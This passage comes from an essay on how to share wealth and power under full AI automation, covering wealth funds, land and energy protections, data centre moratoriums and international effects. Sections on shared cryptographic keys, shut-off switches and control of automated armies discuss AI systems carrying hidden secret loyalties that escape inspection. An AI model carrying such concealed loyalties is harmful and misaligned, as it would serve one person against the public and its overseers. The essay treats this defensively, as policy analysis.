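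A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the public's stake allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

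Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. Paying each person $20,000 at the same rate would require a fund about 20 times larger. The fund might grow that large if AI companies came to produce most of the country's output.

The U.S. Senate bill would allow Congress to spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on payments and on services such as healthcare and housing. Congress would have to approve the spending, so lawmakers who sided with the owners could stop the payments by not acting.

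The fund would also need cash for its payouts. The bill bars payouts that would require selling shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. To pay the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay their shareholders about $700 billion a year in total. Chip makers may be very profitable, but many AI model developers are not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal projection was a loss of $14 billion this year, and argued that a public stake in companies with such losses is a bailout, not a wealth fund. This objection is stronger against buying shares than against Sanders's bill, under which the government would pay nothing for the shares and couldn't use the fund to rescue a failing company.

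Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill does include rules for taxing some companies that move their headquarters overseas. American Action Forum pointed out that it would override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes normally held before a company issues shares. The LPE Project published a defence of the bill by scholars who had proposed that companies pay tax in shares. They warned that if this attempt failed, corrupt private deals between the government and the companies might take its place.

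Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors in June, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

If it did pass, the public would have votes inside the companies while elections still mattered, which a UBI would not provide. But the commission would hold half the votes in every large AI company in the country. A president who gained control of it could influence all of them at once, and might use that power to build an automated army that would make elections easier to ignore.

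### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. The Decoder reported that the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and that OpenAI acknowledged a risk that the gains would concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". The company also suggested taxing automated labour and the returns from AI, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

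OpenAI describes these ideas as early and exploratory. It had received more than 400 responses by June. Salvaggio (2026) criticized the paper as a "policymercial". Nobody can tell whether the fund would pay enough to live on until OpenAI specifies who would contribute and how much.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also proposed "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment. That access could be worth a lot to someone who can rent it out or has land and materials to use it on. But whoever runs the data centre could cut it off, and outsiders without food couldn't wait for a court to restore it.

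Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments will probably need to provide long-term income support if AI permanently reduces demand for labour on a large scale. He suggested a universal basic income, funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, and mentioned universal capital accounts as an alternative. He expected fast growth to provide plenty of money to tax.

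Alongside the essay, Anthropic released a plan that links its measures to the unemployment rate. According to The Decoder, unemployment of about 5 per cent would trigger capital accounts for every newborn, insurance against lower wages, and training subsidies. At about 10 per cent, the government would expand unemployment benefits and help with basic needs. It would consider a UBI, an AI wealth fund or higher capital gains taxes only once unemployment passed its historic highs.

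Waiting for proof of mass unemployment avoids imposing new taxes for a problem that may never come. But workers can slow the economy by striking only while employers still need many of them. If the most powerful measures had to wait until unemployment broke records, people would be asking for a share of the capital after losing much of their bargaining power. The accounts for newborns would start earlier, but today's children would be adults before the accounts could support many people.

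In an earlier essay, Amodei warned billionaires that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", as quoted in Fortune (2026). This is a good argument while owners fear voters and protesters. It would do little to persuade owners whose robots could keep any crowd away, so the tax would have to be in place before they have such robots.

### The White House and Trump Accounts

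President Trump also wants the public to own part of the AI industry, but through voluntary deals. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that he was discussing direct government stakes in AI companies. His administration has already taken stakes in companies such as Intel and US Steel. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies. According to the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, one possible route is to exchange federal funding for shares.

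By July, OpenAI was discussing a government stake of about 5 per cent and hoped other developers would offer something similar. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A 5 per cent stake would give the public a tenth of what it would receive from OpenAI under Sanders's bill, and probably little say in the company's decisions.

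The government would also have a conflict of interest. At the time of the talks, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Officials who profit from a company may regulate it less strictly, and Zuckerman suspected that a fund might serve mainly to protect AI companies from regulation and competition. He also reported that economists warned that the American government, unlike Norway's, would have to borrow to pay for its investments. Quartz added that other countries might distrust partly state-owned American AI companies, as the United States distrusted the Chinese company Huawei. For outsiders, the greatest danger is that the government would come to depend more on the companies' profits than on its citizens, as in the oil states.

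Trump's officials disagree about who should hold the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put them into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children. Vice President JD Vance has said Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware.

Trump Accounts are already a small version of universal basic capital. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year, and charities and local governments can give more. The accounts may hold only funds that track the broad American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025). Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $6.25 billion to the accounts (Fortune, 2026).

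A child's investment account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7 per cent a year would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years, which is far too little to live on. At 50 per cent a year, a return that full automation might make possible, it would grow to almost $1.5 million. Even small stakes could matter a great deal if people received them early and kept them. But the accounts would miss gains that went to private companies, and the money would buy less if land and energy became expensive. Children from rich families would still be far ahead because their parents can add $5,000 every year, and adults with no savings today would get nothing.

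## Which arrangements would protect access to resources and limit the use of force?

A government can stop a payment from one month to the next, as Alaska's governor did with half the dividend money in 2016. A family that lives on such payments would be in trouble within weeks. If it also had a field, a well and some solar panels, it could go on eating while it fought the decision. Holding resources directly also protects people from rising prices. In Bengal, sharecroppers paid in rice did much better than labourers paid in cash.

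But owners with enough robots could drive the family off its field. Land and energy therefore protect people only if something also limits who can use force against them.

### How much may anyone take?

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people come to own land by working on it, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. He also thought nobody should take more than they could use before it spoiled. The spoilage limit would hardly restrain the owners of robots, who could put a whole island to use.

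Robert Nozick defended a weaker condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People may take something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone, or if they compensate those who do. In his example, nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like for water. The same applies to someone who fairly acquired one of several waterholes if all the others later dry up. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common materials may refuse to sell it, because patients are no worse off than before it existed. By this reasoning, the owners would not have to share their robots, but they could not take all the water.

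Left-libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, believe that people own themselves and what they make, but that natural resources belong to everyone equally. In one common version of this view, anyone who holds more than an equal share of these resources owes the others rent on the excess, much as under Henry George's land tax.

In cases B and C, the owners seize their neighbours' acres, which counts as theft under all three views. It is easier to see what the conditions add if nobody yet owns any of the island's 100 acres and each of its 100 people grows 1 unit of food a year. Ten of them then acquire the 9,900 robots from case D and claim 10, 91 or 100 acres. The table shows what they would owe the other 90 people.

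| | Case A: 10 acres | Case B: 91 acres | Case C: 100 acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Nothing | Give up 81 acres | Give up 90 acres |
| Nozick | Nothing | About 62 units of food a year, to bring everyone back to 1 unit | 90 units of food a year |
| Left-libertarians | Nothing | Rent on 81 acres, or 405 units a year | Rent on 90 acres, or 450 units a year |

The main objection to Locke's condition is that nobody can meet it once land runs out. A child born after people have claimed every acre finds nothing left, so whoever took the last acre broke the condition. The previous claimant left only one acre for everybody else, and Nozick pointed out that the same argument applies to every earlier claim, including the first. Locke thought private farming made up for this because it was so productive that a day labourer in England lived better than a king in America. Full automation undermines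 that defence, since the labourer would have no wages. But Locke also wrote that people in extreme need have a right to some of what the rich have to spare, and this right does not depend on whether anyone needs their work.

Nozick's condition requires very little of owners in a rich economy. In case C, the owners could keep 910 of the island's 1,000 units, and if the harvest grew to a million units, they would still owe only 90. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares private ownership only with land that nobody owns. The outsiders might have done better if they had claimed the land first, or if everyone had owned it together.

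Critics of left-libertarianism reply that the fact that nobody made the land supports the claim that it was originally unowned as much as the claim that everyone owned it. An arrangement based on this view may also provide less than the table suggests, because land's share of income is much larger on the island than in today's economy.

None of the three views requires the owners in case A to share anything their robots make. But even Nozick, one of the best-known defenders of private property, would not let them take the whole island and leave the others to starve.

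### Reserving land and energy for people

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith favoured laws that would reserve enough land and energy for people, perhaps without a hard cap on data centres. He thought most governments would step in if lives were at stake, by limiting the resources AI can use or taxing its owners.

If AI became extremely profitable, its owners might pay a tax on energy and take the energy anyway. People would then depend on the government to pass on the money. A limit on what owners can take would guarantee people an amount of land or energy, however much the owners were willing to pay for it.

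Protecting the outsiders' access to land reduces the owners' harvest. Suppose the ten owners of the robots would otherwise have the whole island, but the law reserves 14.4 acres for the 90 outsiders and bars robots from that land. The outsiders can grow 36 units there, just enough to subsist. The owners' harvest falls from about 995 units to 921, a loss of 74. The owners would lose only about half as much if they gave the outsiders 36 units of food instead, but the outsiders would have to trust them to keep giving it.

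The outsiders could also own the 14.4 acres and lease them to the owners. At the rent in case D, the outsiders would receive 72 units a year, or 0.8 each, which is twice subsistence. If the owners stopped paying, the outsiders could take the land back and farm it, but only if they still had tools and seed, and if a court or police force would help them remove the robots.

Energy is harder to set aside for households because homes and data centres often draw on the same grid. A government could guarantee every household a basic amount of electricity at a fixed price and let companies bid only for the rest. American households are not yet close to losing their supply. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), data centres used about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expected that share to reach 6.7 to 12 per cent by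 2028.

### Limits on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much stricter limit in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres across the country until Congress passed laws to protect the public, including laws that shared AI companies' wealth with the American people, required federal approval of new AI products, and let communities reject data centres. Companies that wanted to build would then have a reason to accept a law that shared their wealth. According to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders said when announcing the bill that the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy.

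The bill went to a Senate committee. Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) found little support for the idea in July. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, a group of current and incoming House members called for a vote to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Like Sanders's bill for a wealth fund, it will lapse in early January if it hasn't passed, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

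Congress has instead passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December, to speed up federal permits for power plants and other infrastructure. The act also makes data centres pay the costs of new transmission lines that regulators assign to them, and stops utilities from charging households for extra costs tied to these sites. Federal regulators have 90 days to propose detailed rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, estimated that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules. These provisions protect people from added costs on their bills, but do not reserve electricity for people if companies start to outbid them.

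Most decisions about data centres remain with states and towns, because the sites rarely need federal permits. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order pausing state permits for the largest data centres for up to a year, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. State legislatures have become less eager to attract the industry. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 11 per cent of the bills in the 2026 sessions dealt with new or larger incentives for data centres, down from 32 per cent in an earlier set.

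Local governments have gone much further. By early November, more than 300 local moratoriums were in force in 45 states, according to Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*. In that month's elections, voters approved 33 of 34 ballot measures restricting data centres and rejected all 13 favouring them. Janesville, Wisconsin, will now hold a public vote on any project worth over $450 million at a former car plant. In one count of 34 winning candidates for governor, 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

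These votes are good evidence that ordinary people can still restrict some of the world's richest companies. Residents mainly worried about electricity bills, water and other costs, and most voters were not thinking about full automation. But some of these worries are about early forms of being priced out of resources. In Texas, Clayton Tucker won the race for agriculture commissioner after ranchers told him that data centres threatened their shrinking water supplies.

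Moratoriums, however, are a weak long-term protection. The most common length is a year, and many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. A company that can't build in one county can try the next. A national halt would prevent this, but it would also protect the companies that already own most of the chips from new competitors. Limits on data centres also wouldn't stop anyone from buying farmland for robot farms or mines.

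### Land that nobody can sell

People can also lose land by selling it when they are desperate, as many families did in Bengal. A trust can prevent this by owning the land permanently and giving people long leases. In a community land trust, for example, a non-profit organisation owns the land and residents own the houses on it. Mexico used a similar principle on a huge scale after its revolution, giving villages land called *ejidos* that their members could farm and pass on to an heir but could not legally sell or mortgage.

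Such rules have a drawback in ordinary times, because a farmer who can't mortgage a field may struggle to borrow money for a tractor. Governments can also remove them, as Mexico did in 1992 when it changed its constitution to let villages divide up and sell their land. But a trust that can mortgage its land may lose all of it at once. Civil rights activists in Georgia founded New Communities, often described as the first American community land trust, on more than 5,000 acres in 1969. After droughts and discrimination by federal loan officials, lenders foreclosed on the land in 1985.

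Under full automation, common land also needs a rule to stop one rich member from using up the whole pasture with robots. In 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel addressed a similar problem by barring residents from grazing more cows on the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. A modern commons could limit each member's robots in a similar way.

### Access to machines

Guaranteed access to compute could help outsiders get more from a small amount of land, but it can't replace land. In case B, outsiders have 9 acres and grow 0.32 units each, which is less than they need. If each of them also had one robot, they would grow about 0.45 units each and could survive. In case C, they have no land, so they would grow nothing even with robots.

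A guarantee could be a public data centre, a fixed allowance of compute for each citizen, or a share of all compute. The choice between an allowance and a share matters because the total is growing so fast. If it keeps growing at the recent rate of about 3.3 times a year, allowances that together began as 10 per cent of the world's AI compute would be about 3 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after two. They might still be enough to run a farm, but citizens would steadily lose power relative to the owners. People would also be safer with chips in their own towns than with accounts at a data centre that someone else can switch off.

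Competition law can also protect access to resources. In 1912, the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to let rivals use them on fair terms. Every other railway needed these facilities to cross the Mississippi there. Lower courts later developed the ruling into the essential facilities doctrine. It applies when a monopolist controls something that rivals need and can't reasonably build for themselves, and refuses to share it even though sharing is practical.

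American courts now apply the essential facilities doctrine sparingly, and the Supreme Court stressed in 2004 that it had never formally adopted it. The doctrine would be hard to apply to compute today because several companies sell it. Even a successful lawsuit would only win a rival the right to buy on fair terms, which would not help a person with no money. Competition law would be more useful for blocking mergers. If regulators stopped the companies that own the best models from also buying chip factories, power stations and farmland, no single group could withhold everything that outsiders need.

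### Shared keys and shut-off switches

All these protections depend on courts and police that the owners can't override. dr_s doubted that legal rights would be enough and suggested in *The benevolence of the butcher* that every citizen should hold a piece of the cryptographic key that authorises commands to the AGI. The AGI would obey an order only if enough citizens approved it.

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key like this. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method that works even when some holders refuse to take part. Suppose the secret is 7, and a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that height. The line reaches height 10 after one step to the right, 13 after two and 16 after three. Three people each receive one of these points. Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one person learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the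 axis anywhere. With a curve instead of a line, the method can require three holders, or a million. Newer methods let the holders approve an order without assembling the whole key, so nobody can copy and reuse it.

The difficult part is deciding how many people must approve an order. In a country of a million citizens, it takes 400,001 people to block an order that needs 600,000 approvals, but only 10,001 to block one that needs 990,000. A flu epidemic could also block the second order by leaving that many people too sick to respond. dr_s wanted thousands or millions of people acting together to have real power without letting any one person freeze the country, but wasn't sure how to do this.

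Cohen used a similar case to criticise Nozick. Two people, Able and Infirm, jointly own all the land, and neither may use it unless the other agrees. Infirm can't work but can still bargain for a share of what Able produces, because Able needs permission to farm. A shared key would put outsiders in Infirm's position, since the owners would need their consent even though nobody needed their labour. But if each of a million people had Infirm's veto, any one of them could halt production to demand more from the rest.

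Citizens couldn't vote on every command to every machine, but they might approve broad permissions that expire after a year. Permission to run farms and power stations could continue during a dispute, so that a deadlock didn't leave people hungry or cold, while permission to use weapons would lapse. The arrangement would fail if the owners could secretly build machines that ran without these permissions.

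Shut-off switches would work more like a strike. Trammell and Ho argued that industrialisation may have helped democracy by bringing educated workers together in cities, where they could stop production until they won political rights. Citizens who could turn off robots might gain similar power. Trammell and Ho compared the wider benefit to the protection that the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would give gun owners' neighbours.

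A strike can put pressure on the owners only if the outsiders control the off switches on enough robots. In case D, the island has 10,000 workers, counting robots and people. If outsiders turned off 990 robots, the harvest would fall by about 51 units. Owners who cared only about their income would rather accept this loss than give the outsiders 90 units. The loss would exceed 90 units only if the outsiders could turn off more than about 1,720 robots, or 17 per cent of them. The owners might also respond by building new robots without switches, so the law would have to require switches on new machines, and inspectors would have to check for them.

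Trammell and Ho warned of immense risks if a society installed the switches badly in critical infrastructure. A hacker or foreign government that gained control of enough switches could cut off a country's water, and a few angry people might shut down a hospital. The danger would be smaller if the switches paused machines instead of destroying them, and if they took effect only after a delay and only once many people had used them. But a delay would also give the owners time to disable the switches or arrest the people using them.

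### Keeping automated armies under civilian control

Paul Christiano thought a society could control an automated army without giving every citizen a veto. In the comments on *The benevolence of the butcher*, he argued that governments would have to replace informal checks, such as soldiers' ability to refuse orders, with formal ones to ensure that an army nominally serving the voters actually serves them. He expected formal chains of command to matter much more.

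He also warned that armies find it much harder to inspect an AI system than a physical weapon. A hidden instruction to obey one person might therefore escape notice. But engineers can build machines that reliably follow the law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) recommends that developers make their AI systems refuse to help with coups and let independent experts search the systems, their training data and their code for secret loyalties. It says a company's security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with the models. It also recommends that developers share their systems' capabilities with several independent organisations, so that no small group has the best AI to itself.

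Forethought recommended that governments let no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy their systems from several suppliers. If three suppliers each provided a third of a country's drones and one supplier's drones had a secret loyalty, the other two-thirds could still resist. Forethought also wanted both the legislature and the executive to have enough technical staff to oversee the leading AI projects. It advised against merging those projects into one unless necessary to reduce other risks.

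These measures divide command, which may make it too slow to react in a war. A rule that machines must follow the law also doesn't specify who decides what the law is. If a president alone can replace the judges or rewrite the machines' instructions, the machines may lawfully help that president stay in power. Changes to the instructions would therefore need approval from people the president can't dismiss, such as the leaders of both parties in the legislature.

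Formal checks seem a better place to start than a national key, because governments already know how to divide authority and can write most of these rules into laws and contracts now. But they would protect outsiders only while the government still answered to voters. dr_s feared that existing institutions would become "window dressing" once rulers no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Shared keys and switches are meant to keep rulers dependent on other people's cooperation, so they might be worth developing as a backup in case the formal checks fail.

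### What has to come first?

Controls on automated force are the most urgent, because anyone who already commands a loyal robot army can refuse them. Audits for secret loyalties, limits on how much force one person can direct, and any keys or switches need to be in place before armies rely on the machines. dr_s hoped that a shared key would remain stable for a long time if citizens held it "from the very beginning".

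Land also becomes harder to buy after the robots arrive. An outsider needs 0.16 acres to subsist on the island. If land sells for ten years' rent, that plot costs 0.8 units before the robots arrive, or about 19 months of a landless worker's wages. Afterwards it costs 8 units, and the wage has fallen so far that this is 160 years' pay. Outsiders who get land early also need protection against having to sell it, or they could lose it in the first bad year. Regulators should also block a dangerous merger when companies propose it, because it would be much harder to break up a company later, once it controls a country's food and energy.

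Other measures can wait a little longer. An elected government that controls the police can guarantee households electricity, restrict data centres or provide public compute once shortages appear, although new power stations and data centres take years to build. Trammell and Ho expected new technology to keep giving people more ways to control machines, but warned that the number of politically feasible options may begin to shrink. For example, a reliable shut-off switch might be easier to design in ten years but much harder to get through a legislature.

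## Would these arrangements help people in other countries?

Most of these arrangements would protect only the citizens of the country that adopts them. Senator Sanders's wealth fund would pay Americans, Trump Accounts are for American children, and Norway spends its oil money on Norwegians. If most of the owners live in the United States and China, people in Nigeria or Bangladesh have no vote on how to tax them.

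Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explained that a government can tax the people in its country who gain from a technology and compensate those who lose. When one country gains and another loses, no institution has the power to do this, and governments care mostly about their own citizens. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* found little precedent for large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in aid.

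### How poor countries have caught up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poor countries had plenty of workers but few machines, so each new machine added a lot to output. Suppose a country's output is √(workers × machines). In a rich country with 100 workers and 100 machines, one more machine adds about 0.5 units. In a poor country with 100 workers and 4 machines, it adds about 2.4. Investors therefore have a reason to send machines to the poor country, and its workers earn more once the machines arrive.

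Countries usually started with textiles, because making clothes takes many workers and fairly simple machines, and then moved on to more complicated goods. Korinek and Stiglitz recounted that half a century ago, advisers told South Korea its strength was growing rice. The country built factories instead and became rich.

Full automation would end this advantage, because an extra robot that needs no workers would produce as much in a country with many factories as in one with many unemployed people. Trammell and Patel expected countries' incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up somewhat. But natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, so that is all poor countries would receive from owning all of them.

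A poorer country can keep growing even if it stops catching up with richer ones. Suppose one country has $300,000 of capital per person, another has $10,000, and both stocks grow by 30 per cent a year. The first country stays 30 times richer, but after 13 years the second has as much as the first had at the start. This works only if people in the poorer country own the capital and can get the energy and materials to use it.

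Some countries could become poorer outright, even before automation is complete. Korinek and Stiglitz showed this with a model in which world output is

*Y = KᵃL¹⁻ᵃ*

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* is the share of income that goes to capital. Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 of labour, and a poor country supplies half of the labour and owns no capital. If *a* is 0.4, world output is 132 and the poor country earns 40. If automation raises *a* to 0.7, world output rises to 162 but the poor country earns only 24. The rest of the world gains about three times what the poor country loses, but it has no obligation to share the gain. Wages might recover as people accumulate more capital, unless a scarce resource such as land limits growth.

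Technology that saves natural resources can similarly hurt the countries that export them. Leaving for a richer country might also become harder. The Argument predicted that rich countries would admit fewer immigrants once they no longer needed workers.

### Would these countries be in case A or case B?

A country that loses its export trade still has its land, its government and its army. In case A, the 90 outsiders were no worse off after the owners withdrew, because they kept their 90 acres. A country that grows its own food and makes most of its own tools might be in a similar position.

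It could even do better than in case A if it got some robots of its own. The Argument conceded that cheap AI might help poor countries build industries that sell to their own people, with less need for foreign experts. One reader suggested that villages could pool their money to buy a few robots and use the earnings to buy more. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the economist Alex Imas told Patel that poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany.

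Case A doesn't describe a country that has to import its food well. Korinek and Stiglitz imagined a crowded country with little farmland that sells manufactured goods to buy food. If robots elsewhere make the same goods more cheaply, its workers' wages could fall below what they need to survive, even though no foreigner has taken any of its land. Better farming might help, but perhaps not enough to feed a population that used to rely on imports. Bangladesh also relies on selling manufactured goods, with clothes bringing in more than four-fifths of its export income.

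Even countries with plenty of land could lose control of it. Trammell and Patel reported that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. A foreign-owned mine pays wages today, but if robots did the digging, the country would get only the taxes and fees it could collect. It could nationalise the mine, as many governments did with oil in the 1970s, but it would have to withstand pressure from the owners' government.

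Debt could force a country to sell its natural resources. Suppose a country earns $40 billion a year from exports, and spends $35 billion on imported food and fuel and $5 billion on interest. If the exports disappear, it still owes the interest and may have little to offer its lenders except mines and farmland. In 1875 Egypt's ruler sold the country's shares in the Suez Canal to Britain because he was short of money. The next year he stopped paying his lenders, and European officials soon gained control over Egypt's finances. Britain invaded in 1882.

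Rulers in other countries might also shut their own people off from the land and keep whatever foreign mining companies paid, as Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept most of the country's oil money. The Argument warned that anyone who staged a successful coup would then become vastly rich, which could lead to "endless rounds of violence and mass killing".

Conquest is the most direct way to turn case A into case B. As long as natural resources bring in so little income, a rich country can probably gain more by building robots at home than by fighting for foreign land. If land and minerals later became the main limit on growth, countries with few robots might be too weak to defend themselves.

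### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also come to dominate the others without attacking anyone, by growing faster. Tom Davidson analysed this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and called his conclusions tentative. He argued that AGI could accelerate growth because an economy could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. He noted that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

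If growth does accelerate, an early lead gets bigger. Davidson illustrated this with the equation

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so larger economies grow faster. The table shows two economies that start with outputs of 60 and 40, with *k* at 0.001. At first they grow by 6 and 4 per cent a year.

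| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output for the larger economy, so it can hold only until growth reaches a physical or technological limit.

The equation also assumes that countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If all the other countries traded freely, they would grow like a single economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter, though it and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thought the United States alone could pass half by leading in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share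 to about 70 per cent.

A leader that stopped trading would also lose access to things it can't make. Davidson considered the possibility that every country's output would temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy doubled every year or faster might accept such a loss because it could recover quickly.

Davidson was more convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the technology. Followers can often imitate a technology for a fraction of what it cost to invent. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build robots in Germany. He concluded that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thought such an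 effort was most likely if the United States and its allies extended their limits on AI chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt one.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak them. With a long enough head start, even a small country could then outgrow the others, unless they attacked it or cut off its trade.

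Davidson thought a single company was less likely to succeed. If it started with $1 trillion worth of machines and equipment, it would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion worth in the rest of the world. But he expected each doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrived.

People in the countries left behind wouldn't necessarily be poor. If a country's share of world output fell from 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent while the world economy grew a thousandfold, it would still be 25 times richer. But it would have little hope of winning a war against the leader, or of outbidding it for anything scarce.

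### Which countries have the compute?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. The other 18 per cent is spread across countries with roughly 6.5 billion people in total, so the United States has about 75 times as much per person as those countries do. American companies also own many of the chips in other countries.

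China may struggle to close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

However, no country controls the whole supply chain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but found that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands can therefore bargain with the leading countries for now, but most poor countries supply nothing as hard to replace.

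### Why capital can escape taxes

If a government taxes robots, their owners may invest in other countries instead, because people care much less about where their machines are than about where they themselves live. Trammell and Patel thought this was probably the main reason that governments tax income from capital less than wages.

Full automation would make it easier to move capital. Suppose an investor has $100 million of machines in each of two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but puts all new profits into the other country. If machines earn 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as many machines as the high-tax country after about eight years. If they earn 50 per cent, this takes one year. It takes even less time if machines wear out quickly, because the investor can stop replacing them in the high-tax country.

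The need for workers also ties capital to particular places today, since a factory on an empty island would have nobody to run it. Robots could work almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space.

Tax havens have been fairly easy to punish because they have few workers and therefore small economies. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments they received from America unless they reported accounts held by Americans, and Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. Such threats would not work against a tax haven whose robots had made it richer than the countries trying to punish it.

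### A tax that crosses borders

Owners would gain nothing by moving their capital if every country taxed it at the same rate. Trammell and Patel thought devising a global capital tax might one day be "the world's most pressing problem". AI might help detect countries that cheat and make threats of punishment more credible, but they called this a tenuous hope.

The closest existing arrangement is a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. If a company pays only 5 per cent on $1 billion of profit in a tax haven, other countries may collect the missing $100 million. In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American headquarters from key parts of the system, including the companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*,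 considered this better than abandoning the tax. Bloomberg Government's *‘Side by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026) described how concessions to American companies had exposed weaknesses in the system.

Poor countries have more influence over a tax convention the United Nations is negotiating. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that the current round of talks runs in Nairobi until 10 December and that the final text is due in September 2027. One of the convention's two additional agreements covers taxes on services sold across borders, including digital ones. *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (Eurodad, 2026) reports that all three drafts would be legally binding.

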